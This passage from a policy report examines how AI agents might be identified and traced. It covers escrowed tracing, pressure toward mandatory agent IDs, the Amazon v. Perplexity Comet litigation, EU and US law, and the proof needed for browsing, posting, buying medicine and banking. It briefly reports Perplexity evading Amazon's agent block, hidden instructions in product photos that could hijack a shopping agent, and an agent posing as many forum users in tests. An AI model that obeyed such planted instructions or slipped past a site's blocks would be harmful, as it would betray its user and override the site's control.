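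False matches need a separate safeguard. The provider could review the matching accounts itself and disclose one only when other evidence, such as the text of the forged application, appeared in the same session. Sending the investigator every match would expose the 100 innocent account holders from the example above to find one person.

People would find it hard to discover that they had been improperly traced. Chocron and colleagues want providers to keep requests secret from the agent's operator, since a warning could help an offender escape. In the Chinese system, the authorities don't notify the person they identify either. Notifying people after an investigation ends would let those who did nothing wrong complain, and an outside inspector could review the cases that must stay secret.

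With log search, that inspector could compare each provider's record of requests with the incidents that victims had reported. The inspector could then spot searches that matched no reported incident, and organisations that made requests far more often than similar ones. Chocron and colleagues call for requests to be open to audit but don't say who should audit them.

In the Chinese system, the Center and the ministry each log their own step, and nobody can currently combine the two logs. He and colleagues recommend an independent oversight body, published statistics and regular reviews of which crimes justify a trace. They warn that an inspector who saw both complete logs could link agents to names, which the division is meant to prevent. The agencies could avoid much of this risk by both recording the case number and court order for each trace and showing the inspector only those details.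 The inspector could then detect when the ministry had looked up a name without a matching order, but would need to open the individual case to check that the order named the right agent.

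## Who may demand identification, and for which actions

In the Chinese system, only a legal authority may learn who owns an agent, but any service may turn away an unregistered agent. An identifier can therefore become compulsory in practice while it is still legally voluntary.

### How an optional identifier becomes compulsory

Agents come under pressure to carry an identifier long before most services require one. Suppose one service in ten refuses unidentified agents, and Ana's agent has to deal with ten services to arrange her move, including a removal company and an electricity supplier. If the refusals are independent, an agent without an identifier has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of finishing the job. Ana would probably choose an agent that has one. Once most customers had done the same, services would lose little business by refusing unidentified agents.

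Many websites let a network company that filters their traffic decide whether agents must identify themselves. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* shows how such a company can favour agents that do. Cloudflare reported that undeclared crawlers from Perplexity, an AI search company, couldn't pass its challenges, and it cited ChatGPT's agent, which signs its requests, as an example of good conduct. Cloudflare also works on the standard for those signatures, so it helps both write and enforce the rules. A payment company could have a similar effect by declining purchases from agents without a signed mandate, since few shops can manage without card payments.

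The law may require agent IDs only after businesses already expect them. The American Social Security number began in 1936 as a way to record workers' earnings. Palakodety points out that people once expected such numbers to stay within one area of life, but that regulations now require them for employment, tax, healthcare and financial services. If banks and shops came to expect agent IDs, legislators could similarly present a mandate as a small change to existing practice.

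### Reasons to require one, and who would lose

Services have good reasons to want identifiers. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) argue in the online magazine AI Frontiers that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse. They expect future attacks to be harder to trace than the attack on Hugging Face, because an operator may hide its involvement or an agent may have no human principal. Websites also need to limit traffic from agents, and sellers want to know that an agent's agreements will bind the customer. But these are not reasons for a website to learn who is reading its public pages.

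Small developers would find an identification requirement hardest to meet. A student who writes an agent at home would have to find an issuer that the large network companies accept. An established AI company could easily bear the cost and might gain from having fewer competitors.

Identification also makes it easier to exclude a competitor. In August 2025 Amazon added restrictions on bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to the file that tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. These restrictions work only on bots that identify themselves and comply. By then Amazon had its own shopping assistant and was testing a feature that buys products from other companies' websites.

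Requiring agents to identify themselves would also affect people who don't use them. A website can't always tell which visitors are agents, so it may make everyone without an agent ID prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If the proof involved a login or an identity document, people could no longer read the site anonymously.

### Amazon against Perplexity

The best-known dispute over whether an agent must identify itself concerns Comet, a Perplexity browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for a logged-in customer. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions such as where to click. Only the browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. Browsers normally identify themselves with a user-agent string, but Comet sends the same string as Google Chrome, so Amazon can't use it to tell the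 assistant from a person.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote that Amazon had asked Perplexity in August 2025 to identify its agent and had blocked the agent when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon argues that it can't manage security risks from agents it can't see, and cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet. It also says that the agent may miss the best price and doesn't let customers add a product to an existing delivery. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* adds the complaint that Amazon has to filter out ad views by AI agents before it charges advertisers.

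Perplexity accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Perplexity argued that a customer's agent inherits the customer's permission to use the account (Search Engine Journal).

Educated Guesswork's blog post *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* gives further arguments for Perplexity's side. It points out that other browsers, including Vivaldi and Brave, often identify themselves as Chrome because websites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. It also argues that customers who choose Comet may prefer an assistant that ignores Amazon's sponsored products, and that if a website's terms can dictate what software a customer uses, they could also forbid ad blockers. The post acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions to an agent in a product photo, but argues that this is no worse than the serious security flaws ordinary browsers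 have always had. Identifying the agent wouldn't remove the flaw, but it would let Amazon refuse agents that have it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's shop. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, even if customers had. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it about a week later.

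On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the court found Amazon unlikely to win under either law. The federal law punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission. The court viewed the assistant as a tool and the customer as the person accessing Amazon. The judges worried that a broader reading could expose customers to criminal charges for using an AI browser. On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands while the case continues in the district court.

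The ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide what they are. The court said that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service. The decision depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's, so an agent that runs in the cloud might be treated differently. Educated Guesswork doubts that this distinction makes technical sense, because Perplexity could run a smaller model on the customer's computer and Amazon would object just as much. The ruling could also reduce privacy, because developers now have a legal reason to run agents on customers' own machines, which websites can recognise by their browser fingerprints.

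Amazon has since turned to contract law. In an amended complaint filed on 21 September, it accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, because Meta had declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, although Meta said at launch that the assistant can't see them. Amazon evidently has other ways to recognise an agent, since it managed to block one that doesn't identify itself.

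This dispute is more about control than anonymity. If Ana shops through Comet, she is logged in, so Amazon already knows her name, address and past orders. If Comet identified itself, Amazon would learn only which purchases she had delegated, but it could then decide which assistants she can use.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Several laws require a company to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. A narrower California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead somebody about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A company can comply with either law by stating that an AI is involved, without giving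 an identifier or naming the principal. Because these laws protect people, they matter if Ana's agent telephones a landlord but hardly apply when it fetches a page from a server.

European data-protection law limits what a service may do with an identifier. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers "online identifiers" that can be linked to a person, and its preamble lists internet addresses, cookies and RFID tags as examples. An identifier that belongs only to Ana's agent, such as k4t9, would normally be covered. A service would need a legal ground for collecting it, could collect no more than its purpose required, and would have to delete it when that purpose ended. An identifier for a company's price-checking agent would usually not be covered, because the rules protect living people.

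The GDPR can still apply to pairwise pseudonyms. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that whether coded data counts as personal can depend on whether its holder has realistic means of identifying the person. Ana's pseudonym would be personal data for the issuer that knows her name, but perhaps not for a website that could never find it out. The GDPR also limits demands for identification without banning them, because it accepts fraud prevention as a possible reason to process personal data.

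Under the EU's rules for digital identity wallets, a service that accepts the wallet must not refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires it to identify the user. The rule protects people who use the wallet, but it isn't clear how it would apply to an AI agent acting for one of them.

In the United States, a bank must obtain a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, verify who the customer is, and keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes. EU countries have similar rules, also with a basic period of five years. These laws don't require a separate identifier for the customer's software.

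Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have a general law that requires private agents to register. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of certain high-risk AI systems, but the database would list each product once, not each customer's copy. In China, binding an agent to a verified owner is still voluntary. Hadfield and colleagues describe an Argentine bill and a proposal introduced in Delaware in July 2026 that would create legal entities for agents to operate. Anyone who used such an entity would presumably have to register it, but the proposals, as described, don't require every agent to belong to one.

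### An American official's call for agent IDs

In August 2026, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported remarks by Doug Cossa, who is the intelligence community's chief information officer, not its head. He was speaking at a defence intelligence conference about the government's own computer systems, though the call might sound like one for a national register.

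Those systems have followed the principle of giving each user as little access as possible, but an agent needs enough access to work independently. Cossa said the government could handle this only with a common identity system across its agencies, which it doesn't yet have. An agent's identity would then determine what the agent may do. His office planned to start testing tools in the autumn. In his reported remarks, he did not propose identifiers for private agents such as Ana's.

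The case for identifiers is much simpler inside a government. Agencies own the systems, employ the people who use the agents and already log what those people do. An identifier that follows an agent between two agencies may reveal how an official works, but not private matters such as the official's health or rent.

### Whether every agent should have an identifier

Hadfield and colleagues think identification requirements should depend on the stakes, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Their proposal came out of a workshop in August 2026 with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. A registry would tie each agent to a legally responsible person or company and give it pairwise pseudonyms, a different one for each party it deals with. A business could ignore the pseudonym, check only that it exists, or ask the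 registry for parts of an "agent profile". The registry would disclose the sensitive parts only through a legal process after harm has occurred. Hadfield and colleagues believe companies could start without a new law.

The proposal would stop services from matching records by identifier, but it has two weaknesses. First, the registry could still link all of Ana's pseudonyms, as could any other issuer that assigns pseudonyms itself. Second, the business chooses how much information to ask for. Hadfield and colleagues want the profile to include the principal's identity as standard, and it may also describe the agent's goal. A letting site would find both useful, whatever the risk, and Ana might have to agree to share them to get a flat. Scaling identification to the stakes works only if someone other than the service sets the maximum. In Europe, data-protection authorities could do this under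 the GDPR's rule against collecting more data than necessary.

Amazon says every agent must identify itself, whatever it is doing. An Amazon spokesperson quoted by Constantin compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants. A delivery app can tell the restaurant which company is ordering without naming the diner, and an agent could similarly meet Amazon's rule by giving a product name that millions of customers share. Drake's registry would go much further by giving each agent a permanent identifier. Cloudflare, by contrast, thinks personal assistants need anonymity as much as people do.

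Palakodety wants to phase out permanent identifiers for people, and the reasons apply equally to a personal agent. Language models can memorise a leaked number and repeat it later, and nobody can withdraw a model that others have downloaded. Designers should therefore assume that identifiers will leak and make sure a leaked one can't be linked to anything its owner does afterwards. Palakodety doesn't object to identification itself, and the proposed replacement would still let people enter a number on a form.

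Other critics fear what a government could do with a compulsory system. If an issuer had to certify that an agent was safe, it might need to inspect the agent's instructions and memory, which in Ana's case describe her health and finances. An authoritarian government could use the same inspection to find dissidents. One compromise is to require identifiers only for agents that act for companies and public bodies. People's own agents would use ordinary accounts, which a court could order the provider to disclose. But a fraudster could claim to be running a personal agent, so services would still need some protection when money is at stake.

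### What four common actions require

The table applies this reasoning to four things Ana's agent might do. It assumes the credentials and escrow methods described earlier are available. The periods for reading and posting are suggestions, while those for medicine and banking follow from existing law.

| Action | Harm that someone may need to trace | Least identifying proof that would do | Who keeps the record, and for how long |
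|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a public page | Overload or mass copying | None for light use; an anonymous token if the site is busy | The site keeps a list of used tokens for a day |
| Posting in a forum | Threats, libel and fake crowds | A pseudonym for that forum, limited to one per person | The forum keeps the pseudonym as long as the account or a ban lasts; an escrow holder keeps the name for a year after the last post |
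| Buying prescription medicine | Forged or reused prescriptions | A signed, single-use prescription and proof that the patient authorised the agent | The pharmacy, for as long as medicines law requires |
| Opening a bank account | Money laundering, or an account in a victim's name | The customer's legal identity and fresh approval | The bank, until five years after the account closes |

### Reading a public page

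A single visit to a public page rarely does enough harm to justify identifying the reader. The harm comes from volume, which a site can control directly by limiting requests. Suppose a site accepts 100 anonymous requests an hour from each credential. Ana's agent could read 20 pages about her illness without coming near the limit, while a crawler with a single credential would need 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, to copy five million pages.

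Some tracking would remain. The site would still see the pages requested, a network address and perhaps the fingerprint of Ana's browser. Her agent's provider would see everything the agent read.

Publishers might reasonably want more than this. A newspaper funded by advertising loses money when an agent reads an article and summarises it for its user, even if the agent requests only one page. The newspaper could ask for payment or the name of the product without needing Ana's name. A medical charity would have more reason to admit every agent without a check, because some readers would stay away if they had to prove anything.

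### Posting in a forum

A forum needs to recognise banned people who return and to stop one person from posing as many people, as an agent did in AISI's tests. A pairwise pseudonym lets it do both if each person can have only one on that forum. A label on posts written by an AI would let readers judge them accordingly without identifying anyone.

Tracing a threat or a libel also requires a link to a name, which an escrow holder could disclose under a court order. Keeping that link for a year is reasonable because people in England, for example, normally have one year to sue for libel. Even without a name, the forum could build a history of everything posted under the pseudonym, and other sites might recognise Ana from the details she mentions.

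People will disagree most about whether a forum should require escrow. A business falsely accused of fraud on a neighbourhood forum needs somebody to sue, but on a site for people leaving violent partners, even a small chance of disclosure could keep them from asking for help. From 2007 until its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. Letting each forum choose would avoid imposing one answer on both kinds of site, but it would also let abusive users gather where nobody can trace them.

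### Buying medicine

The proof a pharmacy requires should depend on the medicine. For ordinary painkillers, it may need only payment and perhaps proof that the buyer is an adult. American law is stricter about cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine, which people can turn into methamphetamine. Buyers must show photo identification, and sellers must keep a record of the sale for at least two years.

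A pharmacy needs to know that a doctor issued a prescription and that nobody has used it already. An anonymous tag can show this. Unlike the tags described earlier, it has to leave out the service's name, or someone could use the same prescription once at every pharmacy. If each prescription has a new tag, pharmacies can share a list of used tags without linking Ana's purchases. They need to keep each tag only until the prescription expires.

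The pharmacy will usually need Ana's name as well, to put on the label and to check for dangerous interactions with her other medicines. It can therefore keep a full history of what she buys there, and her card company and courier will have records too. An identifier for her agent would not help the pharmacy trace a forged prescription.

It is less clear whether Ana should have to approve each order herself. A pharmacist might insist on it, because an agent could choose the wrong dose or skip a warning. But someone who uses an agent because of a disability may find repeated confirmations difficult. A pharmacy could accept standing permission for repeat prescriptions and ask for new approval when the medicine or dose changes.

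### Opening a bank account

A bank can't accept an anonymous credential, because the law requires it to know who its customer is. The record of the customer's identity helps investigators follow laundered money and helps victims show that somebody else opened an account in their name. The bank should also ask Ana to confirm the application herself, for example with her identity wallet, because otherwise anyone who stole her agent's key could open an account as her.

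The agent still doesn't need a universal identifier. The bank could give it a credential that works only at that bank, lists what the agent may do and expires if Ana withdraws her permission. The bank would know her name and see her payments, including those to the clinic and the pharmacy, but the clinic and the pharmacy would have no identifier that matched the bank's.

Banks and customers may disagree about how much a bank should learn about an agent. Hadfield and colleagues would let a bank ask for more than an ID before an agent opens an account. The bank could use details such as the agent's model and test results to refuse software with known flaws. Customers might answer that a bank doesn't ask which browser they use, and that a list of approved agents would favour large developers. The bank's argument is stronger when the agent can move money without asking Ana each time, because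 a hijacked agent could empty the account before she noticed.
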